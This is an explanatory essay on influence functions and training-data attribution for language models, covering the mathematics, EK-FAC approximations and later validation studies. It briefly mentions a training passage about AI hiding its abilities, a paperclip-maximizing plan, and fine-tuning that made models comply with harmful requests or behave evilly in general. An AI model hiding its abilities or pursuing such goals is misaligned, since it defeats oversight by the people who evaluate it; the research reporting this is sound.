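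Many matches are not evidence that the model stored the matching text. GPT-2 completed 6% of the passages in a test built from a collection it had never been trained on. Phi 4 completed sentences from a book it had not been trained on, because those sentences were quotations. Liu and colleagues' retrained models completed passages that were no longer in their training data. A match may come from the text itself, from variants of it or from a pattern that anyone could continue, and the output looks the same in each case.

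The lack of a match is just as hard to interpret. About a third of Carlini and colleagues' test passages did not appear in the model's output until the prompt was lengthened from 50 to 450 tokens. In some runs by Morris and colleagues, no sequence was extractable, yet a simple test based on the model's loss separated training sequences from unseen ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 where guessing scores 0.5, so the training text had left a clear trace in the parameters. A model might also return a stored passage with enough words changed that the search misses it. Someone who holds the fuzzy version can therefore always reply that the source is there and the test was too strict, and for memorized passages this reply has often been right.

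Comparing outputs with training texts cannot settle whether language models are retrieval engines, because the retrieval view is that certain training texts cause an output, so that without them the model would have written something else. Retraining without those texts tests this directly. Liu and colleagues could do it because their models were small and they could remove the passages all at once. Measuring each text's effect separately would take hundreds or thousands of training runs, which Carlini and colleagues rejected as impractical for large language models.

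## How influence functions trace an output to training text

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how much more or less probable an output would be if one text had counted slightly more in training. Statisticians have used the method since the 1970s to see how strongly one data point affects a fitted result, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled it to four language models at Anthropic, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

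In such a study, a query consists of a prompt, such as "Inflation is often measured using", and a completion, such as "the Consumer Price Index". The method gives each training passage an influence score, which is an estimate of how much the log-probability of the completion would change if one more copy of that passage were added to the training data.

### The formula

In the idealized case, training finds the parameter values θ* that give the lowest average loss over N training texts:

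θ* = the θ that minimizes (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Here L(z, θ) is the model's loss on text z. Suppose one text, z_m, gets a little extra weight ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimizes (average loss) + ε × L(z_m, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding one copy of the text, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing one. Retraining would find the new parameters exactly, but influence functions estimate them from the curvature of the loss around the old ones.

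At the lowest point of a curve, the slope is zero. The gradient of the average loss, written ∇, is the list of its slopes in every parameter, and at θ* all of these slopes are zero. The extra weight disturbs this balance by adding a pull of ε∇L(z_m, θ*). The parameters then shift by some small amount Δθ, until the average loss pushes back equally hard. The push-back is HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. The two forces must cancel:

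HΔθ + ε∇L(z_m, θ*) = 0

Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

Curvature is like stiffness. In a stiff direction, even a small change makes the model much worse at predicting its training data. Suppose a text pulls equally hard on two parameters, and the loss has a curvature of 100 in the first and 1 in the second. The second parameter will move 100 times as far. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, therefore concentrates the text's effect in directions where the model can change without getting much worse at predicting the rest of its training data.

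The last step goes from the parameters to the output. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. By the chain rule, the change in f is its gradient multiplied by the shift in the parameters:

change in f ≈ −ε ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

Because the loss is minus the log-probability of the training text, the two minus signs cancel. The score then compares the direction in parameter space that makes the completion more probable with the direction that makes the training text more probable. It is high when the two align, especially along directions with little stiffness. It can be negative, but Grosse and colleagues looked only for texts that make the completion more probable.

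This procedure resembles dense retrieval because it compares two vectors and ranks texts by how well they match. But the researchers' software does the ranking, after the model is trained. Every output gets a ranked list, even an output the model worked out from general principles, so getting a list is not evidence that the model looked anything up.

### A local change to the finished model

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Large networks have many solutions that fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The loss may then be flat in some directions, so that H has no inverse, or curve downwards, so that the formula moves the parameters the wrong way. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the formula is undefined under these conditions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*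 (2026) reports that influence functions in their original form also perform poorly in practice.

Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI. G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, is computed as if the model's outputs changed linearly with its parameters. This leaves only the curvature that comes from the loss itself, which is never negative. The damping term λI adds a small amount of curvature, λ, in every direction, so no direction has zero curvature.

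Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what this altered formula estimates. They named it the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters that minimize

(1/N) × Σ D(new output on text i, old output on text i) + ε L(z_m, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ stands for the parameters at which training really stopped. The first term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on its training data. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss departs from a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. It is zero when the output stays the same, so with ε at zero the finished model is already the best solution, even if its training stopped early. The third term penalizes moving the parameters. Minimizing the whole expression amounts to training the finished model a little more on one text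 while holding its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were.

Retraining without the text is a different operation, and Bae and colleagues broke the difference into five parts. Three of them matter most:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution, whereas influence functions describe a small move away from the existing one.
- Damping keeps the new parameters near the old ones.
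- If the original training stopped early, retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the removed text.

The other two parts are the straight-line approximation and errors in solving the equations. In most of the networks Bae and colleagues tested, these were at least ten times smaller. They concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a question about the finished model, rather than one about retraining.

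This matters for the retrieval picture because a text can have its effect well before training ends. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss learning that needs several parts of a network to change together, such as the formation of induction heads, which copy earlier parts of the prompt. A passage that helped build a general skill halfway through training may have almost no effect on the finished model, which already has the skill. If so, the method would undercount the texts behind general abilities, which the pattern version relies on.

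Some newer methods follow the training run step by step and estimate how a text's effect carries through later updates. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that these methods do not need to assume a single lowest point, but introduce other errors. For instance, most were derived for a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use, and small errors accumulate over a long run.

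### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

Even the altered formula takes far too much computation to evaluate directly. A curvature matrix for 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and inverting it would be far harder than storing it. Earlier researchers avoided building the matrix by using LiSSA, a method that approximates the answer in steps. It often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much work as computing a gradient, and it has to start again for every query.

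Grosse and colleagues used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It first treats the network's layers as independent, assuming that a change in one layer does not affect the curvature of another. This replaces one enormous matrix with a smaller one for each layer.

A single layer's curvature matrix is still too big to build or invert. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, so its curvature matrix has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC therefore approximates it using two smaller matrices, which have 17 million entries in total. One has 1,000 rows and columns and records how the layer's inputs vary together. The other has 4,000 rows and columns and does the same for the gradients at the layer's outputs. Their Kronecker product is a matrix of the full size, and it approximates the curvature matrix on the assumption that the inputs and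 the output gradients are statistically independent. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so the software never has to build or invert the full matrix.

The independence assumption introduces errors, and the eigenvalue correction repairs some of them. Any curvature matrix can be described by its eigenvectors, which are directions, and its eigenvalues, which give the curvature along each direction. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors from the two small matrices but measures the eigenvalues from the gradients themselves. In the example layer, this adds 4 million numbers. The software then adds the damping to each eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue.

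To reduce the computation further, they applied all this only to the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the network that process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They treated the attention parts, which move information between tokens, as fixed, and they say this probably misses some influence. For the largest model, they also split each of the small matrices into two blocks.

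Fitting the approximation takes a lot of compute, but researchers need to do it only once per model. In Grosse and colleagues' tests, EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response about as well as LiSSA did, and was much faster. Treating the layers as independent also makes the score a sum with one part for each layer, so researchers can see in which layers a text has its effect.

EK-FAC now works on larger models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran it on open models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors and compressed gradients.

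### Searching the training text

The formula also needs two gradients, one for the query and one for the training text. The software multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse curvature once, then compares the result with the gradient of each candidate text. Most of the computation now goes into the candidates' gradients. Computing them for the whole training set would cost as much as pretraining the model, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues, who put the cost of pretraining at millions of dollars in 2023, tried two ways of reducing the computation.

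The first was a keyword filter, a slightly modified form of BM25, which gives rare tokens more weight. The researchers kept the 10,000 best matches for a query and computed influence scores only for these. The filter works well for finding copies, since even a reworded copy usually shares many words with its source. But it biases a comparison of the three versions of the retrieval picture. It removes passages that influenced the output but share few words with it, so the results will tend to favour the verbatim and fuzzy versions however the model actually works.

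The second was to scan unfiltered text for many queries at once. A training passage has the same gradient whatever the query, so the software can compute it once, compare it with all the queries and discard it. The researchers compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, with a negligible effect on the scores. Scanning unfiltered text removes the bias towards shared words, but it covers only part of the training set. For most experiments, they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. That would be less than 1% of a training set the size of SlimPajama, which has 627 billion.

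Grosse and colleagues chose the size of the scan by estimating how many unfiltered passages they would need to find ten as influential as the keyword filter's top ten. For most queries, the estimate was about 5 million. SlimPajama would make about 1.2 billion such passages, so at the same rate it would contain about 2,400 that influential. This figure depends on a curve fitted to the highest scores, and many of the 2,400 could be near-copies of each other, but it is hard to reconcile with an output spliced from a few texts.

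The researchers usually left out of the published lists any high-scoring passage that owed nearly all of its score to a handful of tokens. Such passages often looked irrelevant, but the researchers do not know whether they reflect errors or real influence. Many of the queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant built on a larger model, while the scores come from the four smaller models after pretraining only. The scores therefore help explain how pretraining made a response possible, but not why fine-tuning led the assistant to give it.

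### Reading the scores

Grosse and colleagues interpret a score of 1 as adding 1 to the log-probability of the whole completion, which multiplies its probability by e, or about 2.72. In general, a score of s multiplies the probability by eˢ. Three scores from the 52-billion-parameter model show the range:

| Completion | Training text | Score | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentences of the Gettysburg Address | A religious text that quotes the speech | 0.452 | 1.57 |
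| An assistant's plan for making as many paperclips as possible | A passage on AI that might hide its abilities | 0.075 | 1.08 |
| "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way" | A review of the novel *The Dinner* that quotes the line | 0.009 | 1.01 |

If the model had given each completion a probability of 10%, one more copy of the text would raise the three probabilities to 15.7%, 10.8% and 10.1%. The first and third texts rank highest for their queries, and the second ranks fourth.

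The influence score does not measure copying. The opening line of *Anna Karenina* is a clear case of memorization, but its highest-scoring source has only an eighth of the score that an article received for the paperclip plan, even though the article contains none of the plan.

Length explains part of the difference. The score applies to the whole completion, and a probability cannot rise above 1. If the model gives each word a 99% chance, the 47 words from the Gettysburg Address have a joint probability of 62%, so their log-probability can rise by at most 0.47. Tolstoy's nine words have a joint probability of 91%, so their log-probability can rise by only 0.09. But length cannot explain everything, since the Gettysburg score is 50 times higher and the passage is only five times longer. The model may also have been less sure of the speech because its wording varies between copies. The query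 and the top match, for example, differ slightly in the opening sentence.

The rest of the explanation is probably that the training set contains many copies and the model has learned them well, so one more copy adds little. For both quotations, all of the 100 highest-ranked passages contained nearly the same text. If the scan covered 10 million passages, a training set the size of SlimPajama would contain about 12,000 such passages at that rate.

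A toy model with a single parameter, θ, shows how this works. Let the probability of a line be P = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ is zero. The training set contains c copies of the line, and everything else in it resists change with a cost of θ²/2. Training settles where the two balance. The slope of log P is 1 − P, and the curvature of the total loss is cP(1 − P) + 1, so the influence formula gives

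score of one more copy = (1 − P)² / (cP(1 − P) + 1)

| Copies in training | Probability of the line | Score of one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.0003 |

The score falls for two reasons. More copies make the parameter stiffer, which increases the denominator, and 1 − P shrinks as the model learns the line. The factor 1 − P appears twice, once for the completion and once for the training text, because a well-learned text produces only a small gradient.

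Adding up the scores of all the copies does not solve the problem. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard estimate for a group of texts is the sum of the individual estimates, and that a total near zero can hide large effects that cancel out. In the toy model nothing cancels, but the sum is still far too low. The 100 copies raised the log-probability of the line by 0.66 in total, while 100 times the last score in the table is only 0.03. Each score measures what one more copy would add at the end of training, when the model has almost nothing left to learn from the line.

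This weakens Grosse and colleagues' argument that the model must have learned each completion from many texts together. In the eight queries whose score distributions they plotted, no training passage scored above 1, and they reason that each completion contains much more information than that. Their conclusion may well be right, and the estimate of some 2,400 equally influential passages supports it, but low scores alone do not establish it. If the resistance in the toy model is 100 times weaker, a single copy raises the probability to 0.97. A second copy then scores only 0.03, although the first copy taught the model the whole line.

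Low scores are therefore weak evidence against retrieval. Comparing scores between queries or models is risky for the same reason. For the inflation query, the top passage scored 0.122 in the smallest model and 0.055 in the largest, although both passages state the answer. It is safer to compare texts for one query in one model, and to read the highest-ranked ones.

On that test, the method detects copying when there are many copies. Grosse and colleagues ran the unfiltered scan on six famous passages, and the top matches always contained the exact words. If the same kind of scan finds no similar wording for an ordinary answer, that counts against the verbatim and fuzzy versions, but only for sources common enough to turn up in a sample. A text that occurs once in the training data would probably not be in the sample. The keyword filter can find such a text if the output shares its wording,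 but neither search is likely to find it if the model has thoroughly reworded it.

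## Whether influence scores find the text that matters

A ranked list of influential texts is useful only if the texts at the top affected the output. Grosse and colleagues showed that EK-FAC comes close to the quantity it approximates, but not that this quantity picks out the right texts. To test this, some researchers have since decided in advance which training texts ought to matter and checked whether these rank highly. Others have removed or altered the top-ranked texts, retrained the model and measured what changed.

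### Tests on fine-tuning data

Most of the tests use fine-tuning, which takes little enough computation to repeat many times. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues concluded that the scores perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. One of their datasets mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 230 harmless ones. After training on such a mixture, Llama 2 complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, up from 0.2%. Training on harmless examples alone had almost no effect, so the harmful examples must have caused the change.

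The influence scores mostly missed the harmful examples. Li and colleagues tried LiSSA, DataInf (an approximation that takes less compute), and a comparison of gradients that ignores curvature. For Llama 2, the top-ranked example was harmful between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, depending on the method. An example picked at random would have been harmful 8% of the time. When the query was a set of instructions for insider trading, DataInf's top-ranked example was an answer about recycling paper. The scores did well only when half of the dataset was harmful.

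Results on the other tasks varied widely. When any training example with the same type of arithmetic problem counted as correct, the top-ranked example was correct at least 94% of the time. When any example expressing the same emotion counted, it was correct between 27% and 44% of the time. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, was correct at least 88% of the time on every task.

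That comparison is weak evidence against influence scores, because Li and colleagues counted an example as correct if it belonged to the same category as the query. This favours any method that looks for resemblance. An example labelled "joy" may well have helped the model learn to recognize sadness, but it would be marked wrong for a sadness query. In the harmful-data test, however, the change in the model's behaviour supports their choice of correct answers, so influence scores did fail there.

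Li and colleagues gave three reasons for the poor results: approximating the curvature introduced errors, fine-tuning may not have converged, and influence is defined by changes in parameters, which need not change the model's behaviour. Later work is relevant to all three.

Better approximations of the curvature, such as EK-FAC, seem to help. Li and colleagues had not tried EK-FAC. Other researchers fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, removed 300 documents, and repeated the fine-tuning five times. Perplexity on 50 test passages was 22.15 after removing random documents, 22.45 after removing those that plain gradient comparison ranked as most influential on the passages, and 23.05 after removing those that EK-FAC ranked highest. The differences are small but well outside the variation between runs, about 0.05. In further experiments that measured accuracy instead,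 removing high-influence documents lowered it more than removing random ones.

The evidence on convergence comes from methods that follow the training run step by step. Deng and colleagues compared these methods' scores with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step and completing the rest of the run, using rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings are identical. For GPT-2, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.48 with a formula derived for a simpler training algorithm, and between 0.73 and 0.84 with the formula adapted to the algorithm actually used. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the adapted formula's correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried and only 0.28 at the highest. These methods can be fairly accurate, but their accuracy depends on training settings that outsiders usually do not know.

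The objection to the definition has held up best. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked the fine-tuning examples of four open models by their influence on whether the model declines to answer unanswerable questions. One example ranked as helpful paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. The researchers selected 2.5% of the examples from either end of the ranking, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained the models. Neither change was reliably better than doing the same to random examples, some effects went in the wrong direction, and varying the weight did not help.

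Luo and colleagues then kept the selected requests but rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage declining. This time the models' behaviour changed as intended, and changed more than when they rewrote random examples. The scores had evidently identified training examples where a change has a large effect. That is useful to a developer who wants to alter a model, but it does not show that the original examples caused the behaviour.

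### Withholding a construction or a fact

The evidence about the retrieval picture comes mostly from pretraining, where nobody can label the relevant texts in advance. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by choosing a property, such as a grammatical construction, and training two models from scratch. They trained one on the full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences that had the property. If only the first model learned the construction, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

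They did this with GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. Each test was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. At 5.6 billion tokens, withholding sentences with reflexive pronouns lowered the score on such pairs from 75% to 50%. The researchers used only the pairs that the model trained on all the text got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong.

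They then drew 5 million training sentences and scored them with three methods. GradSim compares gradients without correcting for curvature. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients of the training texts and queries. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. BM25 served as the baseline. For each training sentence, they subtracted its score for the ungrammatical member of the pair from its score for the grammatical one, to cancel out whatever the two members had in common. The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that came from the withheld text, for the models trained on the most data.

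| Withheld material | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 77% | 78% | 86% | Below K-FAC |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 35% | 45% | 51% | Below K-FAC |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 37% | 15% | 50% | Level with K-FAC |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |
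| Facts, openly licensed text | Below TrackStar | 35% | Slightly below TrackStar | Below TrackStar |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Below TrackStar | 26% | Slightly below TrackStar | Below TrackStar |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts. BM25's perfect score on reflexives means little. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, so after the subtraction BM25 just searches for sentences containing "himself", and the researchers had identified the withheld sentences by the same words. On facts, BM25 did substantially better without the subtraction, which left only the name of the answer to search for.

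Most of the other highly ranked sentences were relevant in some way. For "The boy hurt himself", a supporting sentence might be "The boy hurt his knee", which has a matching pronoun but no reflexive. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore conclude that influential texts are relevant on average but do not always have the property in question.

The rankings still depended heavily on shared words. When K-FAC returned a withheld sentence with a reflexive pronoun, the pronoun matched the one in the test sentence 96% of the time. The model could in principle have learned about "himself" from "herself", but the scores showed little sign of this. The results also depended on contrasting each correct sentence with an ungrammatical partner. For reflexives and words like "anymore", rankings based on the correct sentence alone contained much less of the withheld text. Most published lists of influential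 texts, including those of Grosse and colleagues, have no such contrast.

The models were small, with at most 356 million parameters, and each version was trained only once. The filters were also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "which" questions caught only 62% of the sentences it should have, and 38% of those it caught were wrong. The percentages in the middle rows of the table are therefore less precise than they look.

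### Shaping an answer without stating it

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used 7,731 multiple-choice questions about things such as a country's capital or a person's place of birth. They kept the questions whose two names (for example, the country and its capital) appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it chose the right answer under three different wordings.

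In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in its top ten contained both names. Another 66% contained just one, such as Paris without France. A few expressed the right relation for a different place, like a sentence about the capital of Germany. About a fifth were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to their scoring, which gave a single mention more weight in a very short sentence.

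This result doesn't necessarily mean that influence scores failed, because a passage can influence an answer without stating the fact. The same applies to an earlier result. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, found that it did worse than BM25 at retrieving passages that state a given fact. A passage entails a fact if someone could learn the fact by reading it, and it influences an answer if training on it makes the answer more probable. Suppose a model completes "The chemist was born in" with "Warsaw". The chemist's biography entails this answer. A list of other Polish scientists born in Warsaw does not, but it may still make "Warsaw" more likely after "born in". *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the influential texts that Chang and colleagues found as supporting an answer through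 its associations with the names and the relation, without stating the fact.

The retrained models of Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that such support can be enough. The researchers deleted every sentence they could find that contained both names, along with many that mentioned only one. The full Wikipedia model knew 659 of the facts, and the model trained without those sentences still knew 398 of them, or 60%. Some sentences probably survived because they used unusual forms of a name, and a model can sometimes choose the right option because it is the most common one. Even so, it would be wrong to expect the texts that influenced these answers to be the ones that state them. Keyword search is better for finding where a fact appears in the training data, but a model's answer may have come from other text.

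However, the distinction does not explain every miss. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a certain value. No other text could have taught the model these facts, so the documents that stated a fact also caused the model to learn it. They varied how many differently worded documents taught each fact and asked about it in a format that none of the documents used.

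EK-FAC recovered 70% of the right documents when each fact had one document and 45% when each had 50. TRAK, another gradient method, fell from about 90% to under 10%, and to nearly zero when the researchers added irrelevant documents written in the same format as the question. BM25 did well throughout because every invented function had a unique name. The comparison of internal representations that did best in all of Li and colleagues' tests did badly here. A likely reason is that questions and training examples looked alike in those tests, whereas Yu and colleagues made them look different.

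Some drop is expected, because one more copy of a well-learned text scores low. But unrelated documents outranked the right ones, which is harder to justify. Yu and colleagues traced the problem to the factor 1 − p in the gradient of the ordinary loss, where p is the probability of the correct token. Only a few tokens in a document carry the evidence for a fact. A model that has learned the fact predicts those tokens confidently, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient and the rest of the document outweighs them.

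To fix this, they computed the gradients from a different loss, −log(p/(1 − p)), which removes that factor, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of the harder settings, this raised the share of documents recovered by plain gradient comparison from 1% to 100%. On an older set of real-world facts, changing the loss also made the scores up to 4.9 times as good at selecting documents whose removal affected the retrained model.

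Ordinary scores could therefore miss the sources of the answers that a model looks up, although they did find copies of famous quotations. If a list omits the passages that state a fact, that is weak evidence that the model did not rely on them.

### General features of the query

An influence score reflects all of a query's properties at once. If the query is a sycophantic answer about cooking, the top-ranked texts may share its flattery, its topic or just its length. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that using a single example as the query biases the results towards texts with similar words and syntax. Sindlinger and colleagues summarize this finding more broadly, saying that ordinary scores bring up texts related to generic concepts in the query instead of the trait the researcher wants to trace.

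Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as evil or sycophancy. Kowal and colleagues replaced the probability of the completion with the activation along such a direction, which is closer to the trait. Their method estimates how much each training text strengthens that activation, using the same curvature correction as before.

To test it, they fine-tuned models on datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in general. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil the retrained model was. Concept scores worked best on all four datasets, but ordinary influence scores also lowered the rating substantially. This seems to contradict Luo and colleagues, who found that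 deleting influential examples had little reliable effect. The results may differ because half of the examples here were bad, so even a rough ranking would place many of them near the top. Luo and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning data, where the relevant signal is probably much weaker.

The new method requires researchers to choose in advance which concept to trace and to trust that the direction represents it. They cannot use it to discover a source of the behaviour that nobody had thought of.

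### Groups of texts and repeated runs

Most claims about training data concern a class of texts, such as computer code or fiction about robots, and the effect of a class is not simply the sum of the scores of its individual texts. Matlin and colleagues describe work in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

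Scoring whole documents obscured the useful information in the influence scores, because it combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common grammatical words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead scored individual tokens and penalized about 2% of them during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

Chance also makes a text's influence hard to measure. Two training runs on the same data end with different parameters if the texts come in a different order or the starting values differ. When researchers remove a text and retrain, the result therefore reflects both the text's effect and this randomness. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues showing that the measured effect of a single text is highly sensitive to it. In Sindlinger and colleagues' own results on Wikipedia, the model trained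 on less data got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. They attribute this to the removal of competing answers, but they trained each model only once, so they cannot rule out chance.

One way to reduce the problem is to hold the run fixed, as Deng and colleagues did by removing an example from a single step and leaving everything else unchanged. That gives a clear answer for one run, but finding out what a text does to models in general requires averaging over many runs.

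### Agreement between methods

A list of influential training texts would be easier to trust if several methods produced the same one. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods use gradients, the model's internal states, separate models that represent meaning, or shared words. Rankings of the training data agreed moderately between methods of the same kind but little between methods of different kinds, where agreement also varied by task. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the different kinds capture different notions of influence.

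The same method can rank texts differently depending on how researchers implement it. In a small test with 16 sentence pairs for each construction, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC gave nearly identical rankings, with a correlation of at least 0.97. But when they compressed the query gradients as Grosse and colleagues had, the correlation with the other versions was only between 0.20 and 0.75. The compressed version still came within six percentage points of the best one in the share of withheld text it returned. A text's exact position therefore means little, because two rankings can be about equally good and order the texts quite differently.

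### Drawing conclusions from a list

A list of top-ranked texts is best treated as a source of hypotheses about which kinds of text shaped an output. Matlin and colleagues point out that a readable explanation of the list is also only a hypothesis, because genre, source and shared words can all produce the same score. The list becomes better evidence if researchers define the kinds of text before looking at it, score many queries, and compare the results with randomly drawn texts. Comparing each query with a contrasting one, such as a wrong answer in the same words, helps remove the effect of what the two queries share.

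The known biases affect the three versions of the retrieval picture differently. Influence scores tend to favour shared wording, so a list full of near-copies is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. A list of texts that share hardly any words with the output goes against this bias, so it is more interesting as evidence for the pattern version, but it may also be an error. The recycling answer that DataInf ranked first and the insider-trading instructions both gave practical advice point by point. Someone who expected a shared procedure could have found one there, although harmless examples like the recycling answer had not made the model comply.

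Only retraining can show that an output depends on a text or a class of texts. Researchers have to remove the whole class, including near-duplicates, compare the result with removing the same amount of other text, and repeat both often enough to average out chance. A good list of top-ranked texts cannot replace retraining. For sentences such as "There are few cars", 86% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences came from the text withheld in retraining, the best result for any of the three influence methods. But the model trained without that text still chose the grammatical sentence in 91% of all the test pairs for that construction, compared with 98% for the full model.

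## How the influential text changes as models grow

Sindlinger and colleagues worked only with small models. This limits how far their results apply, because the kind of text that ranks highest seems to depend on a model's size. Grosse and colleagues ran the same queries on four pretrained models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the top-ranked texts mostly shared words with the query. In the largest, they tended to share its subject, its method or its tone. If this is right, the fuzzy version of the retrieval picture describes small models better than large ones, while the pattern version describes large models better.

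### The same query in a small and a large model

One query is a school word problem in which Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The completion works out the total, 72. For the 810-million-parameter model, the researchers show a text from a lawsuit over a falling elevator, in which the two sides argue about whether certain clips count as safety devices. Its only connection to the problem is the word "clips". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text solves a trigonometry problem. The researchers chose to display the second text, which adds up the friends of four girls step by step to explain why people's friends tend to have more friends than they do.

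That second passage also repeats the word "friends", which appears twice in the problem about Natalia. Shared vocabulary may therefore explain part of the passage's score, so the trigonometry passage is probably better evidence of a shared method.

One query contains code for a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to search. The researchers replaced the meaningful names in the program with single letters, which removed the most obvious source of overlap with the training text. For the small model, the influential text they show repeats the letters A, B and C. For the large model, the third-ranked text is a binary search in another programming language, Java, with the usual names "left", "right" and "mid". The two texts ranked above it are also code, including a sorting procedure. The small model's top 100 texts include real programs, but these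 are less related to searching a list.

In the parody query, a user claims to have a rare condition that makes him read facts as their opposites, and asks for a false answer about who is prime minister of Canada. The assistant names Justin Bieber and says he has made Nickelback the official government band and replaced hockey with "ball-in-a-cup". The small model's 50 most influential texts all contained keywords like these but had no deeper connection to the query. The large model's top 50 contained political satire, including a story about villages on a Scottish island negotiating their own Brexit deals, as well as fake news articles and parodies of public figures and cartoon characters.

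This is the most convincing example, because it describes 50 texts instead of one and because a keyword search for "Nickelback" would never find the Brexit spoof. The scores for the displayed texts were:

| Query | Text shown for the 810-million model | Score | Text shown for the 52-billion model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natalia's clips | Lawsuit about elevator clips | 0.411 | Counting friends in a small network | 0.081 |
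| Binary search with disguised names | Repeated letters A, B and C | 0.149 | Binary search in Java | 0.015 |
| False facts about Canada | Remix of a Nickelback song | 2.570 | Spoof about Brexit | 0.096 |
| Whether an AI's helpful and harmless modules should trade favours | Comment on misinformation that shares the phrase "race to the bottom" | 0.681 | Article on designing goals for a cleaning robot | 0.126 |
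| How economists measure inflation | Passage that names the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | Passage that names the Consumer Price Index | 0.055 |

The inflation query is an exception to the trend, since both models' texts state the answer. Grosse and colleagues report that for simple facts like this one, the top 100 texts often contain the necessary information at every model size. Size seems to matter more for open-ended answers, where a text can match an answer's wording or its meaning without matching both.

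In every row, the small model's text scores 2 to 27 times as high as the large model's. Taken literally, the scores imply that one more copy of the Nickelback text would make the small model's answer about 13 times as probable, while one more copy of the Brexit spoof would make the large model's answer only 10% more probable. A larger model may well draw on more texts that each matter less, but the small model probably gave "ball-in-a-cup" a very low probability, so a text with similar words could raise it by a much larger factor.

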